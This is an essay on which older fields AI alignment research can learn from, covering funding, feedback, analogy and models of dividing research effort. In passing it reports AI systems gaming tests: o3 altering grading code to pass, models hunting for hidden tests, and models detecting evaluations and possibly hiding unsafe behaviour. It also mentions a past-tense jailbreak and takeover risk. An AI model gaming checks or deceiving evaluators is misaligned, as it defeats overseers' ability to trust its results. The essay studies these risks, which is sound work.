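# Which fields to compare AI alignment research with, and what the choice implies

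## Alignment research and why it is compared with other fields

AI alignment research is technical work meant to make AI systems, including ones more capable than people, reliably act as intended. The field is small and young, and the people who plan and fund it often turn to older fields for guidance. Some look at drug development, where most candidate treatments fail, and others at wartime weapons laboratories, cryptography or the long search for fusion power. Their conclusions about alignment depend heavily on which field they choose. Much of their evidence comes from metascience, the empirical study of how people organise, fund and do research, and what makes it succeed.

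### What alignment researchers are trying to do

Developers train an AI model partly by rewarding it for a high score on some measure of how well it does a task, but a model can learn to raise the score without doing the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes an example. METR gave OpenAI's o3 a programming-contest problem. Instead of solving it, o3 altered the grading code so that every answer would pass, then submitted a trivial program and received a perfect accuracy score.

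Researchers call this reward hacking, and it has persisted since o3. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models hard software problems in an environment built so that the answer could not leak. Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway, first looking for the later fix in the project's history, then going through the underlying version-control files, and then searching the whole disk for hidden tests. Gui attributes this to training environments that did leak answers, where the models learned that searching earned reward.

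If Gui is right, cleaner environments should remove much of the behaviour. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, and Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, think the fault goes deeper. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that both regard that method as a temporary patch, because it rewards answers that people like, and a system can produce those without pursuing the goals people intended. A false score on a coding test does little damage, but the same gap between what is rewarded and what is intended matters far more in a system whose work nobody can check. Checking is already getting harder. Models can detect that they are in a test and adjust to what the examiner appears to want, according to lectures by Christiano reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026).

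Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three uses of "alignment": doing the task the user sets, avoiding harm to society at large, and avoiding a takeover by AI systems with goals of their own. These aims can conflict. For example, training a model to make fewer factual errors helps with the first and often the second, but someone worried about takeover may object that it makes a possibly hostile system more competent. Which meaning is used also affects which older fields look similar. Making a product reliable resembles ordinary engineering, while guarding against a system that may be hiding its aims is more like computer security.

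A research agenda is a line of work built on one set of assumptions about what the problem is and how to solve it. Alignment has dozens, of a few main kinds:

- Training agendas try to improve the feedback a model learns from, for instance by having models debate each other in front of a human judge.
- Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings, either to reverse-engineer them fully or to build quick practical tools such as detectors for hidden goals.
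- Evaluation researchers test what a model can do and is inclined to do. The tests listed in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025) include some for working autonomously and some for knowledge useful in making weapons.
- Control researchers assume that a model may be untrustworthy and design monitoring and restrictions to stop it doing serious harm.
- Theorists look for mathematical accounts of goals, agents and safe behaviour that would hold for systems nobody has built yet.

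Reis and La Cava (2025), in *Towards Integrated Alignment*, divide researchers more crudely, into those who examine a model's inputs and outputs and those who examine its internal workings. They complain that the two groups barely talk to each other.

### Who does the work and who pays for it

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) counted about 600 full-time-equivalent staff in technical AI safety, at 67 active organisations. This category is broader than alignment because it includes some security and forecasting work. The employers include AI companies, university groups, startups, nonprofits and the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had the largest entry, at 50.

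The count is rough because McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he called an intuitive guess for each organisation. Readers thought the figures for Google DeepMind (30) and Anthropic (40) were too low, and one suggested, based on the size of earlier revisions, that the true total might be 50 to 100% higher. Even if the true figure was double and staff kept growing at the 21% a year McAleese estimated, the field would still have had fewer than 1,500 people in late 2026. Olson (2026) took a different approach in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* and similarly guessed that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

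In McAleese's table, organisations classed under interpretability had a total of about 120 staff in 2025, while active ones classed under agent foundations, the most abstract kind of theory, had eight. The real gap is smaller, because McAleese puts each organisation in only one category and so counts all 40 people listed for Anthropic as interpretability researchers.

Funding has grown much faster than staff. The largest outside funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its head of AI grantmaking puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion likely in 2026. It committed more in August 2026 than in all of 2025. These commitments can cover several years, so actual spending in 2026 will be lower. For example, one grant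 of more than $70 million to the nonprofit Redwood Research runs for two years. Companies also fund outside work, sometimes on a small scale. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers credits worth up to $50,000 for research on openly released models.

Much of this money comes from AI wealth. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, lists as funders employees of the leading AI companies, the OpenAI Foundation, and the investors Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, and suspects that much of the two investors' wealth also depends on AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a forecast by Coefficient Giving's chief executive that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic has since gone public. A crash in AI valuations could therefore reduce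 funding for many research agendas at once, however different their ideas.

### Metascience and the use of past cases

Metascientists count papers and citations, compare the results of different funding schemes, repeat published experiments to see whether the findings hold, and study the histories of laboratories. Alignment cannot supply them with thousands of finished projects, as a mature field can. Nobody has yet had to control a system far more capable than people, so nobody can count how many methods worked on one. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, adds that researchers cannot ethically provoke the worst failures to learn from them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reviews the neighbouring practice of managing AI risk, which it says also lacks a stable scientific consensus because the technology is changing rapidly.

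People working on alignment borrow lessons from other fields. Navaie takes from aviation, medicine and nuclear power the principle that the worse a failure would be, the stronger the evidence of safety must be. He does not adopt aviation's numerical target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, because alignment has no comparable accident record to calculate from. Reis and La Cava draw on immunology and cybersecurity to recommend combining detection methods that work in unrelated ways. These lessons concern how to build and test a system, whereas metascientific lessons concern how to run the research effort, including how many approaches to back, how to divide the money and how long to wait. A comparator field is one whose record people use for these decisions about research.

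The most formal version of such a comparison is reference class forecasting, which has three steps. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the idea in the 1970s to correct the optimism of people who plan from the details of their own project.

1. Choose a set of past cases similar enough to the new one. This set is the reference class.
2. Find the distribution of their outcomes: how many succeeded, how long they took, what they cost. The share of cases with a particular outcome is its base rate.
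3. Place the new case in that distribution, near the middle unless there is good evidence that it differs from the rest.

For example, the planners of a tram line would use the accounts of earlier lines to work out how far each ran over budget, then add enough to their own estimate to cover the overrun on, say, four lines out of five.

Choosing comparable projects is fairly easy for tram lines, but for alignment most of the dispute is about this step. A commenter on McAleese's count tried to estimate how many people a problem like alignment might need. The commenter began with two extremes, the Apollo programme with about 400,000 people and the law of universal gravitation with one, Isaac Newton. The commenter then settled on closer matches, including the Human Genome Project, the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, the particle physics laboratory CERN and the unfinished ITER fusion reactor, and concluded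 that a few thousand focused people can make progress on a major technical problem.

The staff figures came from ChatGPT, but the choice of cases is a bigger weakness. Every project on the list except ITER reached its goal. The list can show that a few thousand people are sometimes enough, but not how often, because it leaves out projects of the same size that failed. People tend to remember the projects that succeeded, so this error, called survivorship bias, is a constant risk for anyone who draws lessons from the history of science.

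### Three questions

People compare alignment research with other fields mainly to settle three questions. The first is whether to spread effort over many agendas or concentrate it on a few. The number of agendas is a poor guide to how spread out the effort already is, because agendas that look different may fail for the same reason. In steering, for example, researchers adjust a model's internal activity while it runs. In inoculation prompting, they ask for mild misbehaviour during training so that the model does not generalise from it to worse behaviour. Yet Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inference-time* (2025), which covers steering, and its *Inoculation prompting* (2025) list the same assumptions word for word, including that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice. An error in that assumption would undermine both agendas. They are correlated bets, meaning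 projects that tend to fail together because they share an assumption, method or tool. The identical wording may partly reflect the compilers' shorthand, though, since they spent only about two hours on each entry, according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025).

Alignment researchers also disagree about whether to fund unfashionable work. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complains that jobs and grants in AI safety favour unambitious problems, and thanks the people who worked on ambitious ones without success. A commenter posting as Buck partly agrees. He is glad that people pursued the theoretical work of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, but thinks that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer models in detail, has probably been bad for the field because it absorbed people who could have done something more useful.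 Their disagreement is about how often work that most colleagues doubt turns out to matter, and a field this young has hardly any cases from which to estimate that.

The last consideration is how likely a solution is in time. The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view as being that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost everything. Christiano hopes that AI systems will work out the answer as they improve. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) is somewhat more optimistic, arguing that by several measures models become better aligned as they become more capable, though not fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes. Its graphs are drawn from the writer's intuitions, as the title indicates. Neither judgement rests on a base rate, which outcome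 records from other fields might provide.

Informed people disagree by more than a decade about what date "in time" means. Field reports that Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he meant that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge and that people who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen facing the US military. Christiano told Patel that, without a slowdown, there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

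Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has the most distant forecast, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. This date comes from Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), an account of a discussion with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027. The dates do not all refer to the same event, and the two forecasts are closer than they look because Erdil still gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI will speed up its own development explosively within three years.

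When powerful AI will arrive affects which comparisons are useful. If Erdil's median date is right, a funder can train a generation of doctoral students and wait for their findings, as funders in biology have done. If Christiano's dates are right, a field that took twenty years to become established is mostly an example of progress that would be too slow. One team at Coefficient Giving plans for powerful AI arriving within a few years, while the others hedge across a range of dates.

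### One grant, two comparisons

Coefficient Giving recently approved its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that aims to scale up rigorous alignment research. It also approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

Someone who thinks of alignment as another Apollo programme would approve of the large grant. Apollo had a stated goal and a deadline, and it needed thousands of people working to one plan, so sixteen small institutes would not have reached the Moon. Someone who thinks of alignment as drug development would object. Most drugs that enter human trials never reach patients, and developers cannot tell beforehand which will, so a sensible investor backs many candidates and expects most to fail. On that view, the $160 million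 should go to sixteen groups with different ideas, unless Irving plans to run several unrelated agendas in one organisation. Both are right about the history, but they disagree about whether alignment researchers already know roughly what they have to build, as Apollo's engineers did, or are still looking for something that works.

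## Features that decide whether a finding carries over

Whether to fund one large alignment institute or sixteen small ones depends on why concentrating the work succeeded for Apollo, why spreading it works for drug companies, and whether those reasons also hold for alignment. Resemblances alone don't settle the question. Alignment has a stated goal and a great deal of money, as Apollo did, but it also has many rival ideas and no agreed way to choose between them, as the search for a new drug does.

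### Why overall resemblance misleads

Counting similarities and subtracting differences is a poor way to judge an analogy, because a similarity can be irrelevant to the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) rejects this rule with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so, because the shared logical rules have nothing to do with why swans flock.

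Some similarities count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. But cold hinders life, so Mars was probably a better home for it 3.5 billion years ago, when the planet was warmer and less like Antarctica.

In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse addressed this problem by distinguishing two kinds of relation. Horizontal relations are similarities between two subjects, such as Earth and Mars both having moons. Vertical relations connect features of one subject to what one wants to predict about it, such as the effect of a moon on the conditions for life. According to Hesse, an analogy is good if the two subjects share observable properties, the vertical relations are causal, and no essential part of the causal relation is known to be missing from the new subject.

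As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, these conditions exclude some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, and predicted that metal points would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between those twelve properties and attraction to metal points.

Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010) keeps Hesse's emphasis on vertical relations but drops the demand that they be causal. Bartha asks for a clear connection, in the familiar subject, between the known similarities and the predicted one. He also asks for reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the new subject, with no critical difference that would prevent it. For example, of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area, so one might guess that of all boxes with the same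 surface area, the cube has the largest volume. To judge the guess, Bartha would list the assumptions in the proof about rectangles and check whether any is known to fail in three dimensions.

The same procedure works on advice about research. Backing many drug candidates makes sense because developers can't tell beforehand which will work, the candidates fail for partly different reasons, trials pick out the good ones, and one approved drug can pay for many failures. Each of these claims needs to be checked separately for alignment. If alignment has no equivalent of a drug trial, a funder could make sixteen grants and have no way to choose among the resulting ideas.

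### Comparing the mechanism stage by stage

*Across the Boundaries* (2008), by the philosopher Daniel Steel, explains why it is difficult to check whether two cases share a mechanism. Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons made by mould, which cause liver cancer in rats but not in mice. People who ate contaminated food had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease, and a trial would have been unethical. Overall resemblance doesn't help either, since rats are much more like mice than like people, yet rats and mice respond differently.

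Steel calls this difficulty the extrapolator's circle. Researchers test a poison on rats because they cannot fully study its effects in people. To know that rats are a suitable stand-in, they must know that the poison acts through the same mechanism in both, but if they already knew how it acts in people, they would not need the rats.

Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the whole mechanism in the animal. They then compare it with the human one only at stages where an important difference is likely, preferably at a late stage through which any effect has to pass. If the effect reaches that stage in both species, earlier differences did not block it. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* describes how this worked for aflatoxins. The first phase of metabolism was similar in mice, rats and humans. In the second phase, mice detoxified the poison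 very effectively, but rats and humans did not. Human cells in the laboratory also showed the same kind of DNA damage as the livers of living rats. Rats were therefore the better guide to humans, and researchers did not have to trace the full mechanism in people.

Howick, Aronson and Glasziou conclude that knowledge of mechanisms can reduce the problem of extrapolation but that nothing entirely solves it. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, argues that Steel's method works better for effects that people have already observed, like the extra liver cancers, than for predictions about something untried. For example, free bed nets reduce malaria if people hang them over their beds, but in some places people have used them for fishing. Statistics from a new region cannot show how people there will use the nets until someone hands them out.

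Advice to alignment funders is a prediction of this harder kind, because nobody has yet had to control a system far more capable than people. Khosrowi suggests studying whatever parts of the mechanism one can isolate. A health agency, for example, could test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask residents what they would do with a net. The advice to spread money similarly depends on four steps: funders back different ideas, groups produce results, tests separate good ideas from bad ones, and developers adopt the good ones. Anyone can already observe the first two. Alignment is most likely to differ from older fields at the testing step, and every benefit of spreading the money depends on that step.

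### Feedback

Feedback is evidence from the world about whether an approach works. Fields differ in how soon it arrives and in how reliably an approach that passes the test also works in use. These differences affect all three questions. Spreading money across agendas is worthwhile only if later evidence shows which ones are good, an unfashionable idea needs results to win over sceptics, and slow feedback delays a solution.

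Alignment researchers can answer narrow questions quickly, but they get poor answers to the question they care about most, which is whether a model will avoid certain behaviour. Navaie explains that they have to show this behaviour will not occur, whereas most AI researchers have to show that a model can do something. For this purpose, the 0.1% of cases that failed are more informative than a score of 99.9%. A general-purpose model can also receive an effectively unlimited range of inputs, so no finite set of tests covers them all.

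Independent checking would make the feedback more reliable. In a pilot study reported in July 2026, Navaie looked for evidence of such checking in ten alignment papers: four on training with human feedback, three on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and safety evaluation, two on mechanistic interpretability and one on robustness. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers that cite one is 0 to 27.8%. Only the four papers on red-teaming, safety evaluation and robustness, where such testing is the subject, reported worst-case or adversarial results. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations in some detail.

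Navaie coded all the papers alone and treats the figures as indicative until a larger study with two coders is finished. The measure also misses later replications by other groups, because a paper can cite only checks that exist when it appears. There is no matching figure for other fields, and a sample of ten biology papers might also score zero. The pilot supports the claim that alignment papers rarely come with an outside check already done, but it cannot show that alignment does worse than other fields.

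But experiments on current models arguably now supply real feedback. METR caught o3 cheating in 2025, and developers can test Gui's 2026 explanation for similar behaviour. Biderman, Khan and colleagues cite more examples in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026). Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported in 2025 that putting questions in the past tense can get around a model's safety training. In the same year, Paulo and Belrose found that sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into readable features, can find different features when only the random starting point changes. This is a reason to be cautious about treating those features as the model's own concepts.

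In all these cases researchers found a fault without waiting for a more capable system. Getting feedback that shows a method will keep working is much harder. Today's models mostly seem nice, but in the discussion Patel hosted, Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how much that shows about how later AI systems, more numerous and more capable than people, would treat humanity. Current models have the same role here as rats do in Steel's account. They are the best evidence available, but how well they stand in for their successors is unknown.

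### Whether the system exists and may work against the test

Fields also differ in whether what they have to make safe exists yet. This matters most for how likely researchers are to find a solution in time, because they cannot finish testing a method on a system that nobody has built. It also strengthens the case for some unfashionable theory, which may be the only way to study such a system in advance. Researchers can study ordinary reward hacking on existing models, but not takeover by a system far more capable than people.

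A good theory could partly make up for the missing system by predicting how a model will behave before anyone trains it. Developers can already predict training loss, a measure of a model's average error on its training data, from the model's size and the computing power they plan to use. Biderman and colleagues want researchers to make similar predictions about safety-relevant behaviour, which they now rarely do.

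Fields also differ in whether the system being tested may work against the test. A bridge carries the same weight whether or not an inspector is present. Navaie notes that aviation and nuclear engineers largely avoid this problem, whereas an advanced model might hide unsafe behaviour during an evaluation, so a pass could itself be a sign of deception. Christiano warns that models can tell when they are being tested, which suggests that alignment research already partly faces this problem. It is less clear how often models exploit this knowledge.

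When the system being studied may be an adversary, using different methods is not enough to make research agendas diverse. Agendas that all rely on a model being unable to deceive its examiners could all fail for the same reason. A long record of passed tests is also less reassuring than in drug development, where a molecule cannot change its behaviour to get approved.

### How much must go right and whether failure can be undone

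Whether to spread effort or concentrate it depends most on whether a field needs only one success or needs every safeguard to hold. A drug company with one effective treatment has succeeded even if its other forty candidates failed. In other fields, a single failed safeguard can allow a disaster.

Whether one success is enough in alignment depends on the stage. While researchers are looking for a method, they need only one that works, and failed attempts waste only time and money. Once companies deploy powerful systems, every system that could be dangerous has to be safe, including those from the least careful developer. Engineers can make this requirement easier to meet with redundant layers of protection, which Navaie says nuclear regulators demand. A disaster then requires several failures at once, but this works only if the layers don't share a weakness.

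Reversibility matters because many fields became safe by having accidents and investigating them. If alignment researchers can do the same, they can try many risky ideas and learn from the bad ones. This works for small failures, since a developer who finds a model cheating on coding tests can retrain it. But the worst failures, as Navaie points out, would be irreversible. The record of a field that learned from crashes can therefore help developers manage everyday faults in AI models, but it is a poor guide to how long it takes to get something right on the first try.

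People learn nothing from failures they ignore, even when the failures are recoverable. Navaie cites the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which happened after people gradually came to accept anomalies as normal.

### Deadlines, maturity and money

Alignment researchers have a deadline set by other people, since a method that arrives after AI companies have built an uncontrollable system may be useless. Apollo also had a deadline, but it could have missed it and still landed people on the Moon in 1971. A deadline like the one in alignment makes a timely solution less likely and is a reason against slow work, fashionable or not.

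Nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, and informed estimates can change quickly. Early in 2026, Patel would have said it was at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, thought AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. The date also depends partly on policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano as giving a 50% chance of disaster if companies go as fast as they can, and as calling for a pause in frontier algorithmic progress until alignment and security are ready. A successful pause would make slower fields more relevant comparisons.

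The case for unfashionable work depends partly on a field's maturity, meaning how much settled theory and method it has. In a mature field, experts who dismiss an idea often have a well-tested theory that rules it out. Biderman and colleagues say that AI research as a whole is far from having such a theory. They compare it to early aviation, when designers adjusted wings by trial and error because aerodynamics could not yet explain why some shapes worked. Even researchers in mechanistic interpretability usually study a single model. When they find a mechanism in the language model GPT-2 Small, they typically do not know whether it also exists in the next size up.

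Popularity is therefore weak evidence about which alignment agenda will succeed. This strengthens the case for funding doubted ideas only somewhat, because a field with little theory also has trouble ruling out bad ones.

The last feature is who pays for the research and what they keep secret, which affects how much real diversity a field has. Alignment's funders depend heavily on AI wealth, and some of the largest employers also sell the systems that their safety staff study. According to Navaie, academics now share code and data earlier than they used to, and the most worrying secrecy is at companies, which hold the most capable models. Only one of the ten papers in his pilot met the standard for transparency. Outsiders often cannot repeat a company's experiment on the same model, and two companies may pursue the same dead end without knowing it. Secrecy also distorts any base rate, because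 companies can publish their successes and leave the rest unpublished.

### AI labour and historical waiting times

In every older field, people did the research and used machines as instruments. Alignment researchers can now hand much of the work to AI, so the waiting times in older fields, often decades, could be much too pessimistic as estimates for alignment.

Mathematics offers the strongest evidence. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that on 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. Later that summer, OpenAI released solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science on which the main results had not advanced for at least a decade. Each solution cost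 OpenAI under $2,000, according to Willison (2026). Yuen (2026) describes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* having spent a couple of years in graduate school on one of the ten, a problem about quantum games.

In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture states that even when some assignment of values satisfies 99% of the equations in a large system of simple equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% of them is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on it since about 2009. Aaronson (2026) describes another case in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*. In November a startup announced that it had used an internal Claude model to prove a conjecture about quantum computing that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved it themselves,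 given some more years.

These results show that AI can solve some problems that had been open for a very long time, but not how often it succeeds. Willison points out that OpenAI did not reveal how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown confirming that the company tried other major problems and failed. Ten solutions would be a 50% success rate if OpenAI had tried twenty problems, but only 1% if it had tried a thousand.

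AI has done so well here in large part because checking is easy. OpenAI released its Unique Games proof with a version in Lean, a language in which software checks every step. With a checker like this, a company can generate thousands of attempts and easily discard the wrong ones. People do not have to understand the proof to know that it is right. Moshkovitz spent weeks working through it with other experts, including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture, and she still did not reach one of the main parts of the argument in her three-hour public lecture.

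The time a field took to solve a past problem includes both finding an idea and testing whether it worked. AI can shorten the search, but adding researchers, human or AI, cannot make a ten-year medical trial finish in a month. Solution times from fields that mainly lacked ideas are therefore now too long to use as forecasts for problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Fields that mainly lacked feedback still provide a more useful guide. Even in mathematics, some checks are slow. Patel and the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson discussed how verifying a conceptual breakthrough can take a century.

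Parts of alignment research are easy to check. Software can verify a theorem about an idealised agent, though not that a real model matches the idealisation. A successful attack is also easy to verify, since one harmful answer proves that a safeguard failed. AI labour should therefore speed up finding flaws more than showing that none remain.

AI may speed up the building of powerful AI even more than it speeds up alignment research, because developers can measure many capabilities with automatic tests. Patel changed his forecast partly because of AI's progress in "verifiable domains" and its implications for AI research. He also grants that models lack some basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive than their test results suggest. If he is right about the overall direction, the deadline for solving alignment could approach faster than alignment research speeds up. In that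 case, finding a solution sooner would not make it more likely to arrive in time.

Fields also differ in how much researchers have to trust the AI models doing the work. The proof checker Lean accepts a valid proof whoever wrote it, so a mathematician can use one from a model that might be deceptive. Someone reviewing a model's argument that its successor is safe has no such checker, and has to consider whether the model would mislead them.

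## Models of when to spread research effort and when to concentrate it

People who cite Apollo or drug development to advise alignment funders usually rely on an unstated model of how research works. They use the older field to estimate the model's unknowns, such as how likely each agenda is to succeed and whether agendas tend to fail together. Economists and philosophers have written out several of these models in full. The advice that follows from the models depends on these estimates, and sometimes reverses when they change.

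### One success, a shared assumption, or every safeguard

Suppose a funder backs n agendas, each with probability p of producing a method that works, and one working method is enough. If the agendas succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For ten agendas at 10% each, this is 65%. The numbers in this and the other worked examples are illustrations, not estimates for alignment.

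Now suppose all ten agendas depend on one assumption, as steering and inoculation prompting both depend on models being poor at deceiving people without practice. Say the assumption has a 20% chance of being true. If it is, each agenda has an independent 50% chance of working, and if it isn't, none of them work. Each agenda still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now 0.2 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰), or about 20%.

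The total chance of success cannot exceed 20%, however many agendas of this kind the funder adds, and the first four already bring it to 19%. The tenth agenda adds about four percentage points if the bets are independent, but about 0.02 points if they share the assumption. Moving five of the ten to a different assumption, also 20% likely and unrelated to the first, would raise the total to 35%.

If all n parts have to work, and each works independently with probability p, the chance of success is pⁿ. Ten safeguards that are each 90% reliable all hold only 35% of the time, and each would have to be about 99% reliable for all ten to hold 90% of the time. Extra money should then go to the weakest safeguard, because an excellent result on one cannot make up for neglect of another. This supports running the work to a single plan, as Apollo did, but not choosing one agenda and dropping the rest.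 Correlation helps here, unlike when only one part has to work. If the ten safeguards always held or failed together, all of them would hold 90% of the time.

### How credit divides researchers

Funders don't assign every researcher to a project, so the spread of effort also depends on what researchers choose for themselves. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that X-rays offer the better chance, so each chemist sensibly uses them. They never find the structure, because only model-building would have revealed it.

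Kitcher gave each method a return function, which is the chance that it succeeds if n people work on it. In his simplest version this is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the method's chance with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly extra people bring it close to that limit. If at most one of two methods can succeed, a community of N researchers does best by putting (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/(2k) of them on method 1, the more promising one. With 100 researchers, k = 0.1, p₁ = 60% and p₂ = 30%, the best split is 53 to 47, which gives an 89% chance of success, compared with 60% if everyone uses the better method.

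Researchers who care only about winning a prize do almost as well. Kitcher assumed that if a method succeeds, everyone using it is equally likely to get the prize. People then have a reason to leave a crowded method for an emptier one, even if they think it is worse. They split roughly in proportion to the methods' prospects, about two to one in this example, and the community's chance of success is still 89%.

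This stops working if a method needs a critical mass of people. Someone who leaves a popular method alone achieves nothing at the unpopular one, so everyone may stay where they are even when a split would be better for the community. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. Spreading a field's effort may therefore require some concentrated authority, and sixteen small grants could leave every agenda too small to make progress. Kitcher calculates that everyone should work on the better method if the whole community can barely bring one method to its full potential.

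Michael Strevens used similar reasoning in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) to explain why scientists give credit only to whoever makes a discovery first. He argued that this rule allocates effort well where a second success adds little to the benefit of the first. Alignment fits that condition poorly because it needs people to repeat safety tests independently, and the rule would give them no credit for doing so.

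Kitcher also assumed that the chemists can recognise a correct answer. In a further model, of two rival theories, he allowed that the evidence may not settle which is true and that a delayed answer is worth less. If everyone works on the theory that is more likely to be true, they gain u₁ if it is true and lose u₁ if it is false. If they divide between the theories, they gain a smaller amount, u₂, but only if the evidence settles the question, which has probability p. Dividing is better if pu₂ > (q₁ − q₂)u₁, where q₁ and q₂ are the theories' probabilities of being true. If those probabilities are 60% and 40%, and the evidence has an even chance of settling the question, dividing is better only if a delayed answer is worth more than 40% as much as an immediate one. On Christiano's dates for superintelligence, it could easily be worth less than that.

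### Communication and agreeing too soon

Researchers who share all their results can also abandon a good idea too early. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, gives the example of four medical researchers who compare a familiar treatment with a new one. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, so only two of them try it. The new treatment is in fact better, but both happen to get mildly discouraging results. After they share these, all four put the probability below 50%. Nobody tries the new treatment again, so no further evidence can correct the mistake. If the most confident researcher had not heard about the other trial, she would still have put the probability at 56% and would have run another trial.

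Zollman simulated many groups of this kind. In some, every researcher saw everyone's results. In others, the researchers formed a ring and each saw only two neighbours' results. The rings found the better treatment more often but took much longer.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) reran Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings. Zollman had made the treatments almost identical, with success rates of 50% and 50.1%. In groups of six, the ring's advantage shrank to about two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and it effectively disappeared at 53%. The advantage was also smaller in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group was right 99.1% of the time and the ring 100%, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully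 connected group.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limiting communication is bad general advice, because a real community cannot know beforehand whether it is in the narrow range of conditions where this helps. They accept that groups benefit from disagreeing for a while when a problem is hard. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) reviews experiments in which limiting information sometimes helped groups of people by keeping their searches varied. He adds that slower agreement is a serious drawback, as do Wu and O'Connor (2022) in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*

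Alignment is a small field whose methods are hard to compare, so it may resemble Zollman's hard cases. Company secrecy is still a poor way to keep research approaches diverse, because it also hides which ones have failed. In Zollman's example, the damage came from everyone dropping the doubted treatment. Rosenstock and colleagues recommend that researchers sometimes test an option they don't prefer. A funder could pay a few people to keep working on a doubted agenda and publish everything they find. This makes sense only while they have informative experiments left to run.

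### Running projects in parallel and cutting them

A funder can also back several projects at first and drop most of them later. The economist Richard Nelson made the case for this in 1961, using the example of a new fighter aircraft. Scherer (2011) works through that example in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*.

A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and fly. If the design proves good, which has a 40% chance of happening, it needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months. The developer picks a good design if there is one and drops the rest.

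| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

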